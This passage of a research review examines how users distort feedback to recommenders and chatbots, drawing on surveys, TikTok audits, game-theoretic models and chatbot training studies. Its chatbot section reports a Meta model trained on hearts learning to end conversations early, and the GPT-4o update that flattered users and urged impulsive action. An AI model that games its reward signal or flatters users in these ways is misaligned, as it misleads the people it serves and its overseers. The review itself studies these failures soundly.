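A participant who reads that an algorithm takes likes into account may press "like" because the researchers seem to want it. Cen and colleagues argue that this effect, known as experimenter demand, can't explain their results. Each participant read only one description of the study and so could not easily guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks that no instruction had mentioned, and simple obedience is unlikely to explain those. Still, the participants knew that the researchers were testing an algorithm, and someone who wanted the test to succeed might have clicked more of everything.

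The drop in likes after the message about listening time may show that people thought about how the algorithm worked, but a merely obedient participant might also stop rating songs on learning that the algorithm gave more weight to something else. Cen and colleagues also say that the message about likes significantly changed the variation in listening time, which overstates a result of p = 0.06. Finally, they argue that the age difference in quick skips counts against demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, because such effects should be the same at all ages. That argument is weak, because younger and older people may have different ideas of how to be helpful.

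The message about likes raised the number of ratings by a similar proportion whether or not participants expected recommendations. This fits poorly with the strategic formula, because if people respond to information about the algorithm only to get better recommendations, the message should have had little effect on those who expected none. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference, but they give no sign that personal gain drove the response to the messages. Some participants may have been helping the researchers or following habits from Spotify. Others may have wanted to teach the algorithm for its own sake, like the players in Treiman and colleagues' experiments who trained an AI that only strangers would face.

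Users' motives matter less for predicting a notice's effect than for the theory. A "like" changes the record equally whether a user presses it because a notice suggests the company would find it useful or because she wants to shape her next playlist. The effect may be smaller than in experiments, though, because few users read a notice as closely as paid participants read their instructions.

### Personal benefit is not disclosure

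Everyone in the experiment knew that the researchers were learning from their behaviour, including those who expected no recommendations. Comparing people who expected recommendations with those who didn't therefore measures the effect of expecting a personal benefit. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require a group who thought they were just listening to music.

The 3.6 extra ratings suggest that the same disclosure could have a larger effect on a service that personalises its recommendations than on one that trains a single shared model. They are not an estimate of the effect of a typical chatbot notice, which resembles the description without the promise because it tells people that their behaviour will improve a model for everyone.

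The three messages more closely resemble a notice that names its signals, as Microsoft's does. Their effects suggest that naming the thumbs buttons would lead people to use them more, and that stressing some other signal would lead people to use them less. This prediction covers songs and other harmless subjects, not sensitive ones such as health.

The experiment also measured how much feedback people gave, not how well it identified their tastes. Suppose a man hears ten songs, enjoys five and likes two of those. If a message leads him to like all five and dislike the other five, he gives eight more ratings and the service can identify his tastes better. If it leads him to like every punk song and dislike everything else, he also gives eight more ratings, but they reflect his wish to hear more punk and are little help in identifying which songs he enjoyed.

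Cen and colleagues did not estimate what participants actually enjoyed, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Their main count also combines likes and dislikes, so it doesn't show whether the ratio of likes to dislikes changed. A new study with the same design could ask people afterwards which songs they had enjoyed, and assure them that their answers would not be used to train anything.

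### What people say they do

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% clearly described strategic behaviour on real platforms, 28% described none, and the rest gave unclear answers. One participant left playlists of a genre running for a day or two to get similar songs recommended. Another used several YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect recommendations on their main account. A third clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they liked, to avoid being pigeonholed.

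The 47% figure is rough. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten sessions, and the share it classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember or imagine similar cases.

Self-reports can miss changes as well as exaggerate them. In the study, 53% of participants said they had definitely or probably changed how they interacted with songs between sessions. But even among those who said they had not, people who read that likes matter gave about two more ratings than people who read the control message. Excluding only the users who say they reacted to a notice would therefore leave some of the effect in the data.

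Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, found more steering on TikTok. They surveyed 100 American users recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nearly 60% said they did something to curate their feed. The respondents were older than TikTok users in general, and earlier questions had asked them to explain why the app recommended certain videos, which may have made them more conscious of their own influence on the feed.

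Curating a feed doesn't always distort the data. Of the respondents, 21% made sure to watch the kind of content they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar controls. If someone likes a cooking video because she enjoyed it and wants more, her feedback matches her taste. But others reported acting against their immediate taste. One watched videos from the "correct" categories to the end even when they were dull. Another pressed like on animal and comedy videos they didn't enjoy, to move the feed away from darker material.

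Haupt and colleagues also asked what people would do if TikTok had a private mode that did not record their behaviour. This comes close to asking about the unaware target, because nothing they watched would affect later recommendations. About 30% said they would watch other kinds of content, for three main reasons:

- 10 respondents would watch things they normally avoided because they didn't want to be associated with them.
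- 9 would watch things they liked but didn't want filling their feed.
- 9 would explore new subjects.

Another 59 said they would change nothing, and 14 of these explained that they did not want to lose personalised recommendations. The respondents were guessing about a mode they had never used, but their answers suggest that much of the effect of recording may not appear in the log, because a video that someone avoided opening leaves no reaction to examine. In the game-theoretic model that accompanies the survey, viewers with minority tastes have particular reason to avoid popular videos they would enjoy, because watching could lead the platform to mistake them for majority viewers.

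Steering can also create false evidence about unrelated subjects. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would watch if they wanted to see fewer make-up videos. Most chose American football or weightlifting. Across several such scenarios, more than half of them explained their choices by referring to content traditionally aimed at men or women. If people do this on TikTok, a woman who is tired of make-up tutorials may look like a football fan in the data. However, the scenarios offered a short list of options, and a real user could just skip the make-up videos.

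Some users try to change what other people see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research in which TikTok users followed accounts and shared posts partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups. The survey in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) asked 100 Americans whether they deliberately interact with or avoid content to change their own recommendations and, separately, whether they do so to change other people's. Asking only about personal feeds would miss users who share a video to help its creator.

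### How far a TikTok feed responds

Users who try to steer a feed are more likely to persist if it responds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured TikTok's response with automated accounts. For each of three topics (cooking, fitness and sports betting), an account watched 25 search results on the topic, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking videos came to make up 44.5% of the cooking account's feed, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. For sports betting, the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%.

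The researchers then copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, which let them compare the effects of different reactions on accounts with the same history. In a test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that began skipping them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not interested". The last share was not significantly different from that of an account with no personalisation.

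A skip therefore roughly halves how much of a topic appears in the feed, whatever the reason for it. Someone who enjoys cooking videos but fears a feed full of recipes can skip some to limit them, and the usual interpretation that they disliked those videos is wrong.

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison five times for each topic. Marking videos "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs. The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again while others continued to reject it. The topic returned significantly more often in the accounts that watched it in 11 of 15 runs after skipping, and in 5 of 15 after "Not interested". A person who wants to keep a tempting subject out of her feed may therefore have to keep skipping it, so strategic skips could appear in her record for months.

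The automated accounts dealt with only one topic, rejected it every time and did not take up another, whereas people like, share, comment and change their minds. Kaplan and colleagues also cite users who complain that "Not interested" doesn't work. A fall from 30.5% to 16% is easy to detect statistically, but a user who still sees a cooking video every few minutes may think nothing has changed.

In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) observed 68 people using TikTok and analysed donated histories covering 2.65 million videos. They found that recommendations did not reflect the actions people had just taken, although many users believe they do. This can be consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' results, since a single like may have no visible effect even though 200 consistent reactions change the feed.

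Mistaken beliefs still affect the data. Someone who likes three comedy videos and then happens to see a fourth may conclude that liking works instantly and start liking more videos. Someone who sees no response may stop giving feedback or give more of it. An analyst predicting feedback therefore can't infer users' beliefs from how the algorithm actually works.

There is also evidence from real users that changed behaviour can alter a feed after the reason for the change has gone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the evidence indicates that the recommender learned from this and changed the mix of content in their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Because these users were not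 trying to steer the recommender, the experiment shows how a recommender responds to altered behaviour but not how often people alter it on purpose.

Findings about particular signals go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests of how likes, follows and viewing time affect the feed and often got different results. For example, earlier studies had found that watching beyond 75% of a video added little to its influence on the feed, but the repeat did not confirm this. Masood and colleagues collected their data before TikTok's American business changed hands and new terms took effect in January 2026. Users may keep following advice that was right for an older version of the algorithm, so a habit that once steered their feed could later just add noise to the record.

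## Following altered signals through retraining

The music player in Cen and colleagues' experiment chose songs at random, so the altered likes and skips were logged but did not affect which songs it played. On a working service, the next model learns from those signals and then chooses what people see and react to. This retraining loop can enlarge a small change in behaviour and preserve it after its cause has gone.

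### How a feed narrows without any strategy

A service logs reactions only to the items it shows, retrains on that log, and then shows more of whatever drew clicks. Suppose a viewer clicks on 60% of the comedies she sees and 50% of the horror films. The service starts with equal numbers of each and sets the mix for each later round in proportion to her clicks in the previous one. Each round then multiplies the ratio of comedies to horror films by 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2. After ten rounds the ratio is about 6.2, and comedies fill 86% of her feed, although her tastes have not changed. An analyst who only counted her clicks would conclude that she hardly cares for horror, but dividing the clicks by the number of films shown in each genre would still give 60% and 50%, as long as the service keeps showing some horror films.

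Suppose a training-use disclosure makes her a little shy about clicking on horror films, so her click rate for them falls from 50% to 45%. After ten rounds, horror films make up 5% of the feed instead of 14%. If she returns to her old habits after five rounds, they still make up only 9% after ten.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated such loops in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. In their simulations, when a recommender was trained on data shaped by earlier recommendations, users behaved more alike, but the recommendations became no more useful to them.

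A loop can also miss a small group's tastes entirely. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* analyses collaborative filtering, in which a service predicts one person's ratings partly from other people's. The service can't show everyone everything, so it fills in the missing ratings with the simplest pattern that fits the ones it has. If it happens never to show a minority the niche items they like, the simplest pattern is that nobody likes those items, and it stops recommending them. This can happen when as few as 2 ratings out of 100 are missing.

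### A game between a user and a platform

None of this requires users to know about the loop. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry study users who do by modeling a repeated game between one user and one platform. The platform first commits to a set of user profiles, each of which predicts how a certain type of person reacts to each item. It also commits to a rule for choosing recommendations based on which profile it estimates fits the user. The user knows both the profiles and the rule, and then decides how she will respond to any item she might get.

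After that, the platform recommends, the user reacts, and both collect their payoffs. The platform updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

new weight of a profile ∝ old weight × probability that the profile gave to her reaction

It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A strategic user works out which profile the platform will eventually settle on for each way she could behave, and chooses the behaviour that maximises

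long-run payoff = average enjoyment once the platform has settled − *λ* × departure from her naive reactions

where *λ* is the effort of acting against her immediate wishes. If the platform could settle on several profiles, she plans for the worst of them.

### One viewer and 200 films

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry illustrate the game with a service that sorts its content into two groups. The numbers below are added to their example. The service has 100 horror films and 100 comedies, and a viewer enjoys 75 of the horror films and 50 of the comedies. She gains 1 by clicking on a film she enjoys, loses 1 by clicking on one she dislikes, and gets 0 for ignoring a film. Effort does not reduce her payoff (*λ* = 0). The platform gains 1 from any click.

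The three profiles are a horror fan who clicks on 75% of horror films and no comedies, a comedy fan who does the reverse, and an omnivore who clicks on 75% of everything. The platform picks 2% of its recommendations at random and makes the rest in proportion to the clicks it predicts.

The three profiles start with equal weight. If the viewer ignores a comedy, the horror fan's weight rises to 67%, because a horror fan always ignores comedies, while the other two profiles each have a 25% chance of ignoring one. If she then clicks on a horror film, the comedy fan is ruled out, leaving the horror fan at 80% and the omnivore at 20%. But a click on a comedy at any point permanently rules out the horror fan.

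A naive viewer clicks on everything she enjoys. The platform settles on the omnivore and recommends all 200 films equally often, so she clicks on 125 ÷ 200 = 62.5% of its recommendations. A strategic viewer never clicks on a comedy. The platform settles on the horror fan, and she clicks on

0.98 × 75% + 0.02 × 37.5% = 74.25%

Both sides gain almost 12 clicks per 100 recommendations. None of the profiles fits her tastes, and by ignoring comedies she steers the platform to the one that serves her best. Strategic users can help a platform in this way when it keeps its algorithm fixed. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that the platform never loses from such behaviour in this example, or whenever its payoff is the same as the user's. It can lose if their interests conflict.

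The platform's forecasts can go wrong when it uses her data to judge a different algorithm. Suppose it considers a filter that makes "toxic" films 100 times less likely to appear, and these happen to be the 75 horror films she enjoys and the 50 comedies she dislikes. The platform forecasts her clicks from the horror-fan profile, but she would change her strategy and click only on comedies. The filter would have removed nearly all the comedies she dislikes, while a horror feed would now consist mostly of films she dislikes.

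| Algorithm | Forecast clicks per 100 recommendations | Actual clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 74.25 | 74.25 |
| With the filter | About 74 | About 98 |

The forecast with the filter is slightly lower than the current figure, so the platform would reject a change that benefits both sides. Checking its forecasts against current data would not have revealed the error, because the forecast for the current algorithm is exactly right.

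The filter is contrived, since it affects only the films that reverse her choice. But the paper also proves a more general theorem that even with very detailed profiles, a tiny change to the algorithm can make the forecast almost as wrong as possible. The proof uses an unusual user whose payoff is based on the squared distance between the platform's payoff and a fixed number. She can be equally happy with two opposite ways of behaving, and a tiny change can switch her from one to the other. Few real viewers are likely to be like that, so the theorem describes a worst case and doesn't estimate the usual error. With naive users and detailed enough profiles, the platform could forecast the effect of any well-behaved new algorithm as accurately as it liked.

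### When a richer user model backfires

A variant of the example shows that adding profiles can lower the platform's payoff when users are strategic, even though it ought to help the platform understand them.

Another viewer enjoys 50 of the horror films and one comedy. This time, each of the three original profiles describes a viewer who clicks on 99.9% of the films it covers. If she ignores the comedy, she still gets the horror feed, because no other profile fits her better, and she clicks on 49.5 of every 100 recommendations. The platform then adds a fourth profile, for a viewer who clicks on half of everything.

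Suppose she has seen ten films of each kind, clicked on five horror films and ignored the rest. Under the horror-fan profile, the probability of this record is about 1 in 10¹⁵, because such a fan almost never ignores a horror film. Under the new profile, it is about 1 in a million. The platform therefore chooses the new profile and recommends all 200 films equally. To pass for a horror fan, she would have to click on most of the horror films she dislikes, and the better feed isn't worth that to her. The new profile matches her clicks better, but it leaves her without a way to steer her recommendations, so she goes back to clicking on whatever she enjoys. The platform then gets 25.5 clicks per 100 recommendations, about half as many as before.

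### Why waiting may not help

In this game, a platform can't stop people from steering by retraining less often, because the user cares only about what she gets once the platform has settled. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry chose that payoff because they think people consider how a platform uses their data without much regard for when.

Delay does matter if people discount the future. Suppose someone loses 1 unit now by ignoring a good video and gains 2 units later from better recommendations, and each week of waiting takes 10% off the later gain. With a six-week delay, the gain is worth 2 × 0.9⁶ = 1.06, so she ignores the video, but with a seven-week delay it is worth 0.96, so she watches it. The claim about delay therefore depends on an assumption about patience, which the music-player experiment did not test.

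Timing also matters in a model where people learn gradually. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) study lenders that approve loans by algorithm. Unqualified applicants can improve their finances, which is hard, or fake their details, which is easier. Both applicants and lenders move towards whatever has been working. Faster retraining can lead to faking becoming the prevailing strategy. Faking a loan application is very different from skipping a song, but the result is a reason to test a retraining schedule before assuming that it is harmless.

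Which records a service keeps can matter as well. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) considers people who can't alter their data but can move to another service, which removes them from the first one's records much as an opt-out would. A service that retrains only on its current users may never reach a stable model. For example, a lender learns to reject people who don't repay, those people leave, and the next model, trained without them, accepts them again. Keeping past records can stop this cycle, at least for some ways of measuring error.

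In Shekhtman and Dean's model, however, old records stay accurate because a person's details and ability to repay never change. Feedback given before a disclosure may not keep its meaning afterward. Pooling it with later feedback keeps data from people who have since withdrawn, but mixes the reactions of informed and unaware users.

### Exaggerating the difference from other groups

On most services, how the platform interprets one person's behaviour depends on how other people behave. Haupt and colleagues model this in two stages. First, a new user sees some of each type of content and chooses what to watch. The platform then uses those choices to decide which type to recommend.

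The paper's main example has three types of video: majority, mainstream and minority. When one parameter is set to 0.1, a minority viewer enjoys 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of minority videos and no majority videos. The three types are equally common in the first stage, and she values the second stage twice as much as the first. The platform recommends minority videos if she has watched at least one of them, or if she has watched no majority or mainstream videos. Otherwise it recommends majority videos.

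If she watches whatever she enjoys, she gains 0.3 from each of the two types of video in the first stage. But the number of videos she watches is random, and she has a 26% chance of watching some mainstream videos and a 74% chance of watching no minority ones. Both happen 19% of the time (0.26 × 0.74), and the platform then mistakes her for a majority viewer.

| First-stage behaviour | Payoff in first stage | Chance of minority videos later | Payoff in second stage | Total |
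|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches all she enjoys | 0.60 | 81% | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Avoids mainstream videos | 0.30 | 100% | 1.80 | 2.10 |

She is better off avoiding videos that she would enjoy nine times out of ten. If others like her do the same, they will appear in the log as a minority with no interest in the mainstream.

Haupt and colleagues also conclude that she would sit through minority videos she doesn't enjoy, but the platform's rule in the example doesn't support this. Avoiding mainstream videos already guarantees her minority ones, so she gains nothing by also watching minority videos she doesn't enjoy. The paper's payoff formula gives a different answer because it requires her both to avoid mainstream videos and to watch minority ones, while the rule requires only one of the two. People do behave this way, like the TikTok user who finished dull videos from the "correct" categories,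 but the example doesn't explain why.

The exaggeration harms the minority too. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, a user would be at least as well off if the rest of her group watched what they enjoyed, because the platform would then have a less extreme picture of the group. In the example, even a feed of only mainstream videos would suit her as well as the one she works to get, since she enjoys 90% of each type.

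### Rating for other people's benefit

Some users accept a less accurate record of their own tastes to change what others see. For instance, book lovers on TikTok have organised to interact more with marginalised authors' work. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* examines when such campaigns succeed.

In the paper's model, the platform summarises everyone's ratings as a few patterns and drops any pattern whose weight is too low. A pattern's weight is its singular value, which measures how much of the ratings it accounts for. If *n* people each give the same book a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, the resulting pattern has a weight of √*n*.

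Suppose 100 readers like only a popular book and nine like only a niche one, which gives the two patterns weights of 10 and 3. If the platform drops every pattern with a weight of 4 or less, it loses the niche pattern and recommends the popular book to all 109 readers. If 20 of the majority then rate the niche book 0.9, although they have no interest in it, the weight of the weaker pattern rises to about 4.6. The platform keeps that pattern and recommends the niche book to the nine readers who like it. The 20 still get the popular book because they rate it higher, but they would have received the niche book if they had rated it above 1.

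The recommendations have improved, but the ratings now reflect people's preferences less accurately. Nine people like the niche book but 29 appear to, so a publisher using these ratings would estimate its readership at about three times the true number. The platform has little reason to discourage the campaign, since it gets better recommendations and more engagement.

The paper also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. It trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, first on real records and then on records altered as if a campaign had taken place. Recommendations for readers of the targeted niche books improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign involved 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books, far more than would likely join a real one.

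### Turning to signals that users don't know about

A platform that distrusts its likes may switch to a signal users have not noticed. As in the earlier Facebook example, this only postpones the problem if users find out and adapt. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry add that each switch erodes users' trust in the platform.

Signals that users don't know about may already be distorted. In the music player, people who expected recommendations listened to each song for less time, although the promise of recommendations did not mention listening time. Users who try to steer a system through the signals they know about can accidentally alter the others.

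A postponement can still be useful because, if an analyst can date when users learned of a signal, the earlier data may be a better guide to unaware behaviour. Faking viewing time also takes more effort than pressing a button. The game uses one effort parameter for all departures from naive behaviour, so it can't show whether users who discovered a hard-to-fake signal would mostly keep behaving naively.

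Haupt and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a platform can use likes, follows and "see less" buttons without accounting for strategic behavior, because pressing a button doesn't require people to give up content they enjoy. Their argument is reasonable for predicting what people want next, but not for learning what they think of the item, as the Blink-182 example showed.

### Giving users no reason to steer

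The alternative that Cen, Ilyas and Mądry propose is an algorithm under which people do best by reacting naturally. They call a platform *κ*-trustworthy if it meets two conditions:

1. The naive user's long-run payoff is at least as high as the strategic user's.
2. The naive user's long-run payoff is at least *κ*.

The second condition rules out useless solutions. For example, users would have no reason to steer the recommendations of a service that only showed videos everyone hates, but they wouldn't want to use it.

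The conditions could hold for the viewer who enjoys 125 of the 200 films. If the platform adds a profile of someone who clicks only on those 125 films, and she clicks on whatever she enjoys, the platform settles on that profile and she enjoys 99% of its recommendations. She then no longer has a reason to hide her taste for comedies. The fourth profile added earlier backfired because it matched another viewer's strategic clicks, whereas this one matches natural behaviour.

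In practice, a platform doesn't know which profile is missing. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry therefore recommend letting people choose between several algorithms and making it easy to report bad recommendations. A viewer could pick a comedy feed when she wants one, instead of keeping a second account. Haupt and colleagues suggest promising users that mainstream viewing will not affect their recommendations. If the minority viewer believed the promise, she could watch mainstream videos freely. They also suggest giving minority content more weight and choosing the first videos more carefully. These proposals rest on theory, and neither paper tests them on a live service.

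Even a perfectly trustworthy feed would remove only one motive for altering feedback, the wish to improve one's own recommendations. The 20 readers who promoted the niche book already had the recommendations they wanted. Someone might also keep a health question from a chatbot because the company stores conversations.

### How much users would have to know

In the repeated game, the user knows every profile and the exact rule for choosing recommendations. No training-use disclosure gives people that much information.

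Cen, Ilyas and Mądry acknowledge that full knowledge is a strong assumption. They say that imperfect knowledge would only make the effects worse, but leave that case to later work. Imperfect knowledge could also reduce the effects, since a viewer with no idea how the platform learns may click on what she enjoys, which causes no distortion. A viewer with the wrong idea may harm both herself and the platform. If the viewer with 75 good horror films and 50 good comedies hid her taste for horror by mistake, she would get a comedy feed and click on 49.5% of recommendations, compared with 62.5% if she had clicked on what she enjoyed. With such mistakes, the proof that steering never hurts the platform in this example no longer applies. In Shekhtman and Dean's model, by contrast, imperfect knowledge makes the services' task easier, because people whom a service would reject sometimes use it anyway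 and so appear in its data.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will be mostly non-strategic and extremely limited in how far they reason, and that any strategy they use will be fairly cooperative, such as supporting a favourite creator. About half of respondents in the surveys described earlier reported steering their recommendations, which suggests that steering is more common than the paper predicts. But liking a few comedies to brighten a feed requires much less foresight than working out which profile a platform will eventually settle on.

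An analyst can use these models to identify comparisons that could go wrong, especially forecasts for a new algorithm based on data gathered under an old one. To estimate the size of the error, the analyst would also need to know what users believe about the system, including any mistaken beliefs.

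## Judging ratings and regenerations in chatbot records

When a music service misreads a skipped song, the mistake mostly affects that listener's recommendations. A misread thumbs-down can change a chatbot's answers for millions of people, depending on how the developer uses feedback in training.

### From a heart to a retrained chatbot

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of answers. The researchers collected a million answers and labelled each one 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. They deliberately chose the sample so that 10% of the answers had hearts. They then trained a reward model on these examples to estimate the probability that a user would give an answer a heart.

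The researchers then had the chatbot write four answers to each prompt and trained it to produce more answers like the one the reward model scored highest. Other reward models, based on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight hearts received and tested each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

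| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot said "bye" more often because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, answers containing the word were twice as likely as the average answer to have a heart. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to users who had not finished talking. The hearts in the training data were sincere, but the developer had treated a friendly farewell as praise for the answer.

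The reward model was nevertheless very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. It could lose that accuracy if a notice changed how people use the heart. The last version received only 280 more hearts per million answers than the first, so a notice that persuaded users to give a heart to one more answer in every 3,600 would produce the same increase without any change to the chatbot.

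Like the uniform shift described earlier, a distortion that affects every answer to a prompt equally would barely change the trained chatbot. If informed users stop giving hearts in conversations about illness, whatever the chatbot says, the best of the four answers probably still ranks first. But if they withhold hearts only from answers that repeat their diagnosis, the chatbot will learn to give vaguer answers.

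Developers can also give user feedback a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators who chose between answers, because user signals were noisy even after heavy filtering. The team tested five of these signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They used these only to help select example answers for training, so a change in users' habits would have less influence here than in the experiment with hearts.

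Some developers collect feedback without rating buttons. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model use WildChat users' next messages to judge how satisfied they were with the answers. They trained a reward model on the resulting 186,000 labelled answers, and it performed about as well as conventional ones trained on annotators' choices.

### How thumbs contributed to a flattering GPT-4o

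On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

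The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. If raters like flattery, a trial that counts their ratings will favour a flattering model, so the trial could not independently check the training.

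OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish how much weight it gave to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or any results from training without them, so we can't tell from this episode how small a bias can cause problems. OpenAI also did not suggest that users rated differently because they knew their ratings were used for training. The episode does show that a bias in sincere ratings can persist through both training and testing when a developer weakens the signals that would have counteracted it.

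Peng and colleagues provide better evidence that a small bias can matter. Some WildChat users complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, and the researchers corrected 572 labels, only about 0.3% of the data, that had counted such refusals as bad answers. Without the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored 28.5% instead of 90.4% on a test of whether it favored proper refusals. It scored 97.0% instead of 72.0% on favoring helpful answers when requests were harmless, because it had learned to rate refusals lower in general.

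The 572 errors did so much damage because they all skewed the labels for one kind of answer in the same direction. The same number of random errors would probably have done far less damage. Similarly, a disclosure that changes how a few people react to one kind of answer could do more harm than one that makes everyone slightly less generous.

### Training one's own assistant or everyone's

People have more reason to give careful feedback if it changes their own assistant. Suppose a user likes short answers, and the chatbot gives her a correct but long one. A thumbs-down may save her reading time every day if her ratings personalise her assistant, but she gains almost nothing from it if they train a model shared by millions. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) suggests letting feedback directly affect a user's later conversations, because that would make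 giving feedback more worthwhile.

Users of a shared model have a different temptation, which is to exaggerate their ratings. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) considers users who give the lowest or highest possible score to pull a model towards their own view. Suppose nine people give an answer an average of 5 out of 10, and a tenth thinks it deserves 7. An honest rating raises the average to 5.2, and a 10 raises it to 5.5. Among a million raters, giving a 10 instead of a 7 would raise the average by only 0.000003 points. People who exaggerate on a popular chatbot must therefore be expressing themselves or overestimating their influence.

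Privacy gives people a reason to withhold feedback in both cases, though they may be worried about different audiences. If an assistant remembers a user's feedback, she may avoid rating an answer about a pregnancy in case the subject comes up while a colleague is looking at the screen. If the feedback trains a shared model, she may worry about the company's staff seeing it or about what the model could reveal to strangers.

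Many products do both kinds of training but don't make clear which one a feedback button affects. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) advises designers to explain whether feedback will change the model for all users. It warns that people who see no clear benefit may avoid giving feedback, or give meaningless responses if feedback is required. Company assistants fall between the two cases. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues are exploring models tailored to particular organisations, where a programmer's feedback might be weighed against that of 50 colleagues rather than millions of strangers.

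If users know how their feedback is used, a thumbs-up probably more often means "give me more of this" when it trains a personal assistant, and "this is a good answer" when it trains a shared model. A developer who pools the two kinds of rating would mix requests with opinions.

### The missing experiment

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv turned up no study that varies whether users are told their feedback trains a chatbot and measures how they then rate or regenerate its answers. A journal may have published one, or a company may have run one privately.

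The closest experiment is *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025). Its chatbot told some participants it would remember their conversation and others it would not, then asked them for facts about themselves or for their feelings. But a chatbot can remember a conversation without training on it, and the participants were sharing personal information rather than judging answers.

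Public records of real conversations can't show how disclosure changes feedback either, because their users usually all received the same disclosure. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Meta's BlenderBot 3, all of whom had agreed that selected conversations could be released for research. Much of the research on learning from follow-up messages uses WildChat, whose users also knew that their conversations would be shared.

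Any claim about how disclosure changes a particular chatbot signal is therefore a prediction. The findings from the games and the music player suggest that some people will use their feedback to teach the AI, while the studies of privacy notices suggest that others will hold back. Which response is more likely depends on how much effort the signal takes and what it reveals about the user.

### Thumbs

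People may give a thumbs-up because an answer was correct, but they also use it to say thank you, show agreement or encourage a chatbot that has finally done what they asked. A thumbs-down can mean that the answer was wrong, the chatbot refused to help, or the user disliked its tone.

Nie and colleagues found that ratings in Meta's records had several such meanings. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and then rated the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. The balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model could therefore predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation, without judging the answer.

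Disclosure seems more likely to change thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than any other signal. These ratings take almost no effort to give, they don't affect the answer the user has already received, and some companies mention them specifically in their notices.

Disclosure may lead some people to rate more often in order to teach the AI. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, choosing many of them because they had given feedback. Among the 152 who had written comments about answers, the most common main motive was to contribute to AI development. A notice could also increase ratings by telling people that the buttons exist. Of the 78 respondents who had never used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, 34.6% said they had not known about them.

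Telling users that their ratings train the AI could make those ratings more accurate. A user who thinks of the next person to ask the question may mark down a flattering answer that she enjoyed. But she may also rate an answer on a subject she knows little about, or reward the style she thinks an AI ought to have.

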